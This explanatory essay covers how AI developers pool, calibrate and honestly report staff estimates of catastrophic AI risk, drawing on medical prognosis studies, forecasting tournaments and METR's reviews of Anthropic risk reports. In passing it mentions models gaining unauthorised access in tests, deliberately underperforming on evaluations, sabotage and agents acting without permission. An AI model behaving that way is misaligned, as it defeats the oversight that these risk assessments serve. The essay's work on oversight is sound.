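Five employees answer separately, and their estimates of the chance of a serious incident this year are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. If the company wants one figure, it could honestly report the mean (8.6%), the median (2%) or the geometric mean of odds (2.4%). It would calculate the last by converting each probability to odds (10% is 1 to 9, or 0.111), multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.

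If the company had promised to add safeguards at 5%, the rule would determine whether it had to add them. The organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing any answers.

### Which average to use

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% | 8.6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| The lowest becomes 1 in a million | 8.6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |

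One very high estimate can raise the mean a lot, and one very low estimate can pull down the geometric mean, which becomes zero if anyone answers zero. Neither changes the median, but for the same reason the median would still be 2% even if the two most worried people were nearly certain of an incident.

The right rule for combining the answers depends on why they differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this by working out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if one of several accounts of the situation is true and nobody knows which. This fairly describes five employees who disagree about whether the safeguards work.

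The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds a consistency argument for averaging probabilities. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third. The post also points out that expected harm is proportional to probability. If an incident would cost a billion dollars, the possibility that someone who said 30% is right matters much more than whether the lowest answer should have been 0.1% or 0.001%.

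The case for the geometric mean of odds rests mostly on its past performance. According to a reply to the post, the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently beaten the mean on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which tournament forecasts improved further when researchers moved the pooled odds away from even. But few tournament questions concern one-in-a-thousand events, where the pooling methods give the most different answers.

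Two examples from the replies show why the numbers alone can't determine how to combine estimates. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. In the second, nine people give the same 1 in 100 million for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, but the tenth says 1 in 10, having looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus. Here only the tenth person's answer is useful. An organiser who sees one answer far from the rest needs to find out what that person knows.

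Sometimes no average of the answers is right. Two engineers both start from a 10% chance that a safeguard has a hole. Each then finds separate evidence that triples the odds, so each answers 25%. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so the chance is 50%, higher than either answer. Averaging is also wrong when the answers are about different risks. If the security team puts the risk of theft at 1% and another team puts the risk of sabotage by the model at 2%, the chance of at least one is between 2% and 3%, depending on how much the two risks overlap, while the average is only 1.5%.

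For deciding how much protection a risk deserves, the mean is the best default because it gives weight to the possibility that the worried minority is right. But one person can inflate the mean, so the organiser should also publish the median, the geometric mean of odds and the spread. Five people who all said 2% would have the same median as the five above, but they would need a very different discussion.

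### What a formula adds to a doctor's judgement

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, so it helps to have a source that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Doctors have formulas that predict survival from measurements. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes one built from 4,301 seriously ill patients in SUPPORT, the American hospital study, and tested on another 4,028. It used the patient's diagnosis, age, days already spent in hospital, neurological function, cancer status and 11 physiological measurements.

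The formula was as good as the doctors at distinguishing patients who would live 180 days from those who wouldn't, with a c-statistic of 0.78 (guessing would score 0.5). Its probabilities were slightly better calibrated than the doctors'. Combining the formula with the doctors' estimates raised the c-statistic to 0.82. Adding the doctor's estimate also significantly improved another hospital formula, in *Prediction of Survival for Older Hospitalized Patients*.

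Combining the doctors' estimates with the formula's brings a modest gain, and it can only cancel errors that the two don't share. When Zhong and Lynn split SUPPORT's cancer patients by diagnosis, the doctors and the formula erred in the same direction in every group.

Formulas tend to look best on the patients used to build them. The English researchers who had doctors and nurses agree on estimates for 1,018 palliative care patients also used those patients to develop the PiPS scores, which leave out clinicians' opinions. In 2011, Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues reported in *Development of Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS) predictor models* that PiPS-B, the version that needs a blood test, correctly classified 61.5% of patients as having "days", "weeks" or "months or more" to live. Doctors were right for 52.6%, nurses for 52.3%, and their agreed estimates for 53.7%, though the difference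 between PiPS-B and the agreed estimates could have been chance. After a correction for testing the scores on the patients used to develop them, the scores were right 57.3% of the time.

The advantage had disappeared a decade later, when Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues (2021) tested the scores on new patients in *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*. Among the 1,484 patients with complete data, PiPS-B was right for 910 and the agreed estimates of doctors and nurses for 914, or just over 61% each. PiPS-A, which needs no blood test, was significantly less accurate than the agreed estimates. *A systematically structured review of biomarkers of dying in cancer patients* covers a Korean hospital where both scores were more accurate than clinicians. Among 202 patients there, PiPS-A was right for 52.0%, PiPS-B for 49.5% and clinicians for 46.5%.

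A formula can also be biased. Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, tested four older tools on the same British patients, and none beat the clinicians. One of them, the Feliu nomogram, gave estimates that were too low. Its median chance of surviving 60 days was 28.9%, compared with the clinicians' 50%, and 47.1% of the patients lived that long. The researchers suggest using such tools as a second opinion, which is sensible because they are about as accurate as the clinicians.

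### What could play that part for AI

AI developers could check staff judgement against incident counts, test results and explicit models of how harm happens.

Counting incidents is the simplest check on an estimate. Anthropic eventually found four cases of unauthorised access after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one in 35,000. If its staff had put the chance at one in a million per run, that estimate would have been far too low. A count of zero is less informative. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim of "less than one in a million" takes about three million clean runs. Counts also miss incidents that nobody noticed, and behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in ordinary use.

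Test results show what an AI model can do, but someone still has to work out how much harm would follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of its risk models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The researchers first estimated these factors for attacks made without AI, using case histories and intelligence on past attacks, and then asked how AI changes each one.

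Small changes compound quickly in such a model. In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of doing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about $51 million, five times as much. An employee who thinks "AI makes attackers about 50% better" might not reach that figure unaided.

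*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, connects the factors to test results by having experts imagine an AI model for which a particular test task is the hardest it can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with access to that model could write a certain kind of malware. Once a company has a table of these estimates, it can look up a new one whenever a model passes a harder task.

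Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attack types. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more as the tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI models, which developers most need to know about. Seven of the nine risk models showed more expected harm with the AI of the time than without it, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree.

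GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a similar approach to biological attacks, drawing on past cases, expert judgement and rates from comparable events. None of these models has been tested the way PiPS was in 2021, so their output is a second opinion that might be too high or too low.

### Why dividing by the doctors' error fails

Dividing survival forecasts by the Chicago study's factor of 5.3 would overcorrect even in Chicago, and it would do more harm elsewhere.

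In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors expected 554 patients to live more than 12 weeks, and 377 did. Dividing by 5.3 would correct 12 weeks to 16 days, but only 33 of the 554 died within three weeks. The correction would have replaced forecasts that were right more than two-thirds of the time with much worse ones. The doctors also expected 99 patients to die in their third week. Of these, 46 died sooner, 11 died that week and 42 died later, so no single multiplier would have helped much there either.

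People also adjust their answers to offset a correction they know about. Staff who expect the company to multiply their answers by five can write down a fifth of their real estimate.

### Scoring the people who answer

It is much safer to measure each person's own errors on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. For each question, a respondent gives a median, a low figure they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over ten questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated person's range about once.

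Each person gets a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by luck, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. A person's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff, here 0.05. The calibration scores below are calculated from the counts, and the information scores are invented.

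| Person | True answers below the range / in its lower half / in its upper half / above it | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 4 / 4 / 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 69% | 2% |
| B | 3 / 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% | 30% |
| C | 0 / 3 / 5 / 2 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 31% | 10% |

B gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside six of them. The plain mean of the three risk estimates is 14%, and the weighted mean, which leaves B out, is about 4.5%. If B had said 0.1% instead of 30%, leaving B out would have raised the mean from 4.0% to 4.5%. The method doesn't assume that people are too hopeful or too alarmed.

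At an AI company, the questions might be how many alerts the monitoring system raised last month, how a new model scored on a test whose result staff haven't seen, or how long outside testers took to get around a safeguard. The questions should be as close as possible to the real subject, because someone who knows the alert counts may have no special insight into the risk of catastrophe. Ten questions is also a small sample. With a cutoff of 0.05, about one well-calibrated person in twenty would get zero weight through bad luck.

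For yes-or-no questions, the organiser needs a proper scoring rule, under which people get their best expected score by writing what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is proper, an employee who thinks an event has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 for writing 10%, 0.10 for writing zero and 0.13 for writing 30%. Counting how often people were on the right side of 50% isn't proper, because the same employee would do equally well with 10%, 1% or zero.

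### Structured group methods

In the Delphi method, an organiser collects estimates, circulates them without names, and asks everyone again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the method's core as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Murray's team used a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which participants answer privately before and after a discussion. The organiser then combines the second answers mathematically. Participants don't have to agree on a joint figure, whereas the English doctors and nurses agreed on one.

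To reduce overconfidence, people using IDEA also estimate a quantity in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. One person may be 60% sure of their range and another 95% sure, so the organiser rescales the ranges to a common confidence level before comparing them.

Discussion seems to bring people's estimates closer together only when there is something new to learn. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument with prizes for persuasion changed few minds. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range when they saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. A company choosing between another workshop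 and another experiment should probably run the experiment.

### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2025 the institute scored many of the tournament's questions about the near future. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025.

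Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, found the same tendency when he scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Company insiders were therefore more accurate here than the people with the best general forecasting skills. Todd was more bullish than most, but he forecast that models would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

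These results are about forecasting how fast AI improves, which is a different skill from forecasting harm. One of the few tests of forecasting harm is the laboratory trial in which the research group Active Site randomly gave some people access to large language models to see how much this improved their practical laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, so the results were probably less worrying than they had expected.

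A person can therefore underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks while overestimating the harm that will result, and correcting one error would worsen the other. The forecasters didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to skill. They thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement from language models, an outbreak would be only twice as likely.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. For an epidemic of that size, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. According to a summary, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the estimates fell back close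 to 0.3% when experts assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. We can check whether a model has passed the virology test, even though we can't score the 0.3% estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel in which more than 300 experts regularly answer questions about what will happen in AI by a given date. Following the same people over time will show who errs and in which direction, which a one-off survey can't do.

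### The objection that these numbers mean nothing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. There are no comparable cases and no such theory for human extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

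A forecaster's record doesn't help much either, they argue, because it wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first scores better, they calculate, one would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

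Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, and that most of the questions aren't about rare events. If both answer the same questions, and all the events have true chances spread evenly between zero and 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough with the logarithmic score. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could write that many, for example about whether a batch of tasks will trigger a serious alert. But the number needed grows as the probabilities shrink. It would take about 11 million questions to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million, so the objection still holds for the smallest risks.

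Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They advise an uncertain forecaster to choose the high end of their range. However, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of their beliefs. Someone evenly split between one in a million and 1% should say about 0.5%. That is far above the geometric mean of the two figures, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the right figure for calculating expected harm.

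One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's suggestion that restricting AI would increase it. A company that releases a model has acted as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a number. Another reader raised the harder problem that p(doom) doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. An astronomer can give the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, since making a system controllable is part of making it useful. For a company's own estimate, the interviewer can partly solve this by naming the safeguards and asking for the risk with and without them, as the biological study did.

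The essay's objection concerns public policy. It grants that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, and it accepts forecasts of AI milestones. The objection does apply to a developer that uses a risk rating to persuade the public that its work is safe enough, and that developer owes the public the evidence behind the rating.

### Which estimates can be corrected

A company can correct its staff's judgements about capability thresholds because outside tests supply answers within months. It can score those judgements against the results and give more weight to the people who were more accurate. It can also time a random sample of tasks with and without AI, as METR did, and adjust a team's claims about its own speed by that team's measured error. The adjustment would apply to the same people and question that the company had measured, and the company could repeat the measurement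 as the tools improve.

Risk ratings can be partly corrected. Staff can learn how often incidents occur and how many of those are caught by monitoring, but not how often an undetected incident becomes a catastrophe. Splitting the rating into steps shows which parts have evidence, but doesn't make the total accurate. Wright and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that probabilities recombined from their parts were no better calibrated than direct judgements, and warn that recombining magnifies any bias the parts share.

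We can't calculate a correction for p(doom) because there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. Wright and colleagues conclude that without feedback, an analyst can only make sure that the judgements are consistent, for example across dates. Consistent estimates can still all be too high or too low, so the organiser should leave the p(doom) answers as people gave them.

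## Reporting the estimate without softening it

After the organiser combines the answers, somebody has to write the sentence that a board, a regulator or the public will read. The Chicago doctors had an estimate for every patient, but they would have given nearly two-thirds of the cancer patients a different figure or none at all. Medical researchers have tested several ways to get doctors to be franker. Some measured whether the conversation about prognosis took place and others measured what the patient believed afterwards, and the two results often differ.

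### Getting the conversation to happen

The cheapest method is to give patients a printed list of questions before they see the doctor, including questions about what to expect from the illness. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 2,678 patients. Patients with a list asked slightly more questions, but that result no longer holds if any one of six of the trials is left out. Lists helped more reliably when they came with instructions or when doctors encouraged patients to use them, and had no clear effect without either.

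Patients with a list were also slightly more anxious a week later. In *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations*, one of the pooled trials, patients with a question sheet were more anxious than others right after the consultation, but less so if the oncologist had addressed the questions on it. Raising a hard question and leaving it unanswered may be worse than not raising it.

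*Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life* (Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues, 2017) reports the VOICE trial, which trained both doctors and patients. The trial included 38 oncologists and 265 patients with advanced cancer. The researchers randomly assigned half of the oncologists to less than two hours of training, with feedback from people playing patients. Those doctors' own patients had an hour of coaching with a question list, then up to three phone calls. In recordings of the next consultation, communication had improved overall, most clearly in how actively patients took part. Doctors and patients also made 38% more statements about prognosis and treatment, but that increase alone could have been chance.

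*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that reminded clinicians by default to hold "serious illness conversations" about prognosis and goals. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine American cancer clinics, which adopted the system in random order. An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received a list of up to six high-risk patients with appointments in the coming week, and an email comparing how often they and their colleagues held these conversations. They also got a text message on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out. The share of high-risk visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

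All these clinicians had already been trained in such conversations and had spent about a year receiving emails that compared them with their colleagues, yet the rate was still below 4%. The list of named patients and the reminder therefore probably caused most of the difference, though the trial could not separate their effects.

The improvement lasted. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that, over 40 weeks, the share of high-risk visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% before the reminders to 13.5% after, though most visits still had none. Fewer patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life (7.5%, down from 10.4%), but use of hospice and intensive care did not clearly change. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness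 communication* is the protocol for a trial with 166 clinicians that compares prompting the clinician, the patient or both.

### What patients understand afterwards

In the VOICE trial, more talk did not bring doctors' and patients' beliefs closer together. Both estimated the patient's chance of living two years, choosing from steps such as "about 25%" and "about 50/50". Their answers were at least two steps apart for 59% of patients in the trained group and 62% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Manz and colleagues did not measure what patients understood.

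Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies with 1,780 patients and found that most methods did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis. Ten of the studies had a high risk of bias. They concluded that direct discussion works better than handing out materials. Their table offers modest support for this, since understanding improved in five of the ten studies that directly involved professionals and in none of the other three, which relied mainly on booklets, videos or recordings. With so few studies, that difference could be chance.

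One of the better trials in the review had 207 patients. Oncologists went through a booklet with them, the patients took it home, and they returned later to decide on treatment. Their understanding improved, and the gain was larger one to two weeks after the first consultation.

Observational studies look more encouraging. Researchers followed 590 American patients with advanced cancer and asked whether a doctor had ever told them how long they had left. Only 17.6% recalled an estimate, although 71% wanted one. Among patients willing to guess their own survival, the median guess was 12 months for those who recalled an estimate and 48 months for the others. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* covers five studies of the link between disclosure and understanding, all of which found it to be positive. In *Discussions of life expectancy and changes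 in illness understanding* (2016), patients who reported recent discussions of life expectancy came to understand their illness better.

This link probably arises partly because doctors speak more openly to patients who already accept that they are dying, which would explain why it is weaker in the trials. Patients who were told a prognosis still greatly overestimated their survival. The median estimate they recalled hearing was six months, which was fairly accurate, since they lived for about five. But their own estimates were roughly double what they had heard.

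Stockler and colleagues and Smith-Uffen and colleagues recommend giving worst, typical and best cases to reduce such misunderstandings. The review of disclosure studies found that patients preferred these ranges to a median, but that preference doesn't show that they understood the ranges better.

Ranges can also be misprinted. Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024) corrected their article *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* because missing words had made it give the worst case as "36 months or longer". For a median survival of 12 months, the worst case should have been less than three months, with 6 to 24 months most likely.

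### Whether frankness does harm

Doctors fear that bad news will damage their relationship with the patient as well as take away hope. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Among the 590 American patients, those who recalled an estimate rated their relationship with the doctor no worse than the others did. They were sadder on average, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age, illness and other factors. *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology* describes a randomised trial in which structured conversations did not achieve the main goals, such as peacefulness at the end of life, but did reduce anxiety.

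Other studies did find distress. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* surveyed 201 people in Chile and found more distress or depression among those who knew their cancer was incurable. *Potential Adverse Outcomes of Shared Decision Making about Palliative Cancer Treatment* links fuller information about treatment options to more tension and helplessness shortly after the consultation. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* calls the evidence on distress mixed, but notes that evasive doctors can lose patients' trust. It found limited evidence that stating uncertainty reduces hope in patients who want the discussion.

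Bad news probably upsets some people, at least briefly, and up to 30% of patients with advanced cancer don't want to know their life expectancy. A doctor can first ask whether a patient wants to know. A board or regulator has no comparable reason to avoid a developer's risk estimate, because finding out the risk is part of its job.

The general public is a harder case because a company can't ask millions of readers whether they want to know, and no medical trial has tested the effect of an alarming figure on a whole society. Axios noted during September's debate that people outside AI companies heard a 10% risk as a safety alarm, and compared it to a warning from Boeing's head of safety just before take-off. That is a reason for companies to explain what a number means when they publish it.

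### What a board or regulator can copy

A board can send the company the same list of questions before every risk decision. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a similar list, an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or reject, each with a short explanation. The assumptions included that nobody had directly trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests.

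METR's follow-up mattered more than its list of questions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

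As with patients' lists, the person who has to answer should commit to using it. A board's list could include these questions:

1. What probability did staff give, and for what event and period?
2. What was the highest estimate, and what reason did that person give?
3. Who has changed the wording since the first draft, and why?
4. Which facts did the company leave out of the version for outsiders?
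5. What would make the company raise or lower the estimate?

The reminder trial suggests making disclosure the default. The survey organiser could send the results to the board on a fixed date unless a named executive stops it in writing, with a copy to the board. The company would then have to act to withhold an estimate, whereas now it can often do so by doing nothing.

The VOICE result is a reason to check what the audience understood. A week after the presentation, each director could write down the probability they remember and what it refers to. If the paper's estimate was 1 in 300 and half the directors write "1 in 10,000", the presentation failed even if the speaker was frank.

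The company should also file together the belief distribution, the best guess and the wording it published, so that any shift between them, in either direction, is visible.

### What words such as "very low" lose

People who agree on a phrase may mean different probabilities by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, wrote in 1964 that he had meant about a 65% chance. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

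Words can make a small risk sound larger than it is. In a 2004 British study, Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told patients taking statins about side effects in either words or percentages. Those who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average. Those who read "0.04%" put it at about 2%, still far too high but much closer. A company that writes "very low" when it means one in a million may therefore frighten readers without intending to.

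AI risk ratings have the same problem. METR's 2025 review calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Anthropic's models "very low" in one place and "low" in its closing summary. The difference between those two ratings was news in August 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests survey options for the chance that a model could replace a researcher, and the one closest to "very low" is "<1%". Some readers would call a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills many people very high.

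The usual remedy is to print the number next to the word. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its probability phrases numerically. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even with the definitions available. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

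A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" conveys as much uncertainty as "low" does, and it shows readers how much. This addresses the best argument for using words instead of numbers, which is that a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

### Who controls publication

An outside review protects an estimate from softening only if the company can't soften the review. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. Anthropic published its own report together with METR's review and an internal one, and noted that the report's authors did not endorse every concern the reviews raised.

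Anthropic could have redacted sensitive passages from the 2026 review of automated research or vetoed its publication, but it did neither. Even an unused veto may lead reviewers to tone down their criticism in advance. Selective vetoes would also distort the public record. If evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones, readers will see criticism in 25% of reviews instead of 40%. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

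Anthropic did let METR state publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been noticeable. By contrast, in the pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of its confidential information. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgement.

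METR has a good way of showing what changes between drafts. It published its original review of the automated-research section beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original. METR (2026) also published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A company could likewise publish the first draft of its own estimate after removing anything dangerous.

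Some redactions are reasonable, since details of a safeguard can help people get around it. In 2025 METR read the full text, judged the redactions justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. At METR's request, Anthropic also summarised some of the redacted material on how its models compared.

### What companies must file

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.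 The public can't request those summaries. None of these documents has to include a probability.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In it, they have to estimate the systemic risks and explain why they consider them acceptable. The estimate can be a number, but the code also allows a word such as "moderate".

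A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks to investors, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list many hazards but little reason to state how likely each one is. These disclosures also concern harm to the company. Microsoft's 2024 annual report, for example, warned that problems with AI could damage its reputation or make it legally liable.

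A developer could truthfully tell the public that a risk is "very low", a regulator that it is "acceptable", and investors that it "could seriously harm our business". An auditor should ask the developer which event, period and probability each statement refers to. If the probabilities differ for the same event, the developer should explain why.

### A worked one-page report

In this invented example, a company has used the questionnaire about AI agents that act without permission. The report uses a scale on which "very low" means less than 0.1% a year and "low" means 0.1% to 1%.

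| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Our AI agents, acting without permission, cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage during 2027, by any route. |
| Assumptions | We keep our present models and safeguards. The estimate does not cover later models. |
| Estimate | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 ("low"). This is the average of the staff's belief distributions. |
| Belief distribution | Of every 100 points, staff put 50 below 1 in 10,000, 30 between that and 1 in 1,000, 15 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and 5 above 1 in 100 (averaging 5%). |
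| Best guess | Staff's single figures average 0.2%. |
| What staff would tell a regulator | These figures average 0.1%. |
| Respondents | We invited 60 randomly chosen technical staff, and 46 answered. If the other 14 had averaged 2%, the estimate would be 0.7%. |
| Outside view | Ten forecasters who read the same file averaged 0.05%. |
| Main disagreement | The most worried staff point to an intrusion that our monitoring missed in a test. The least worried point out that no agent has yet caused serious damage. |
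| Known gap | Our monitoring does not cover two contractors' platforms. |
| What would change the estimate | Up: an outside body confirms an intrusion that we missed for a week. Down: outside testers fail to evade our monitoring for three months. |
| Changes since the first draft | The first draft said "very low". The organiser changed this to "low" to match the scale. We removed one sentence about how the monitoring works. |
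| Control | An outside evaluator ran the survey and can publish its review without our approval. We will update the estimate by 1 July 2027. |

About four-fifths of the 0.3% comes from the five points above 1 in 100, since 5% of 5% is 0.25%. Anyone challenging the estimate should therefore start with the missed intrusion that worries those staff.

The averages also fall from 0.3% in the distributions to 0.2% in the best guesses and 0.1% in what staff would tell a regulator. If the company had published only the last figure, the risk would have looked a third as large, on the border of "very low". Publishing all three would also have revealed any tendency among staff to exaggerate the risk to a regulator.
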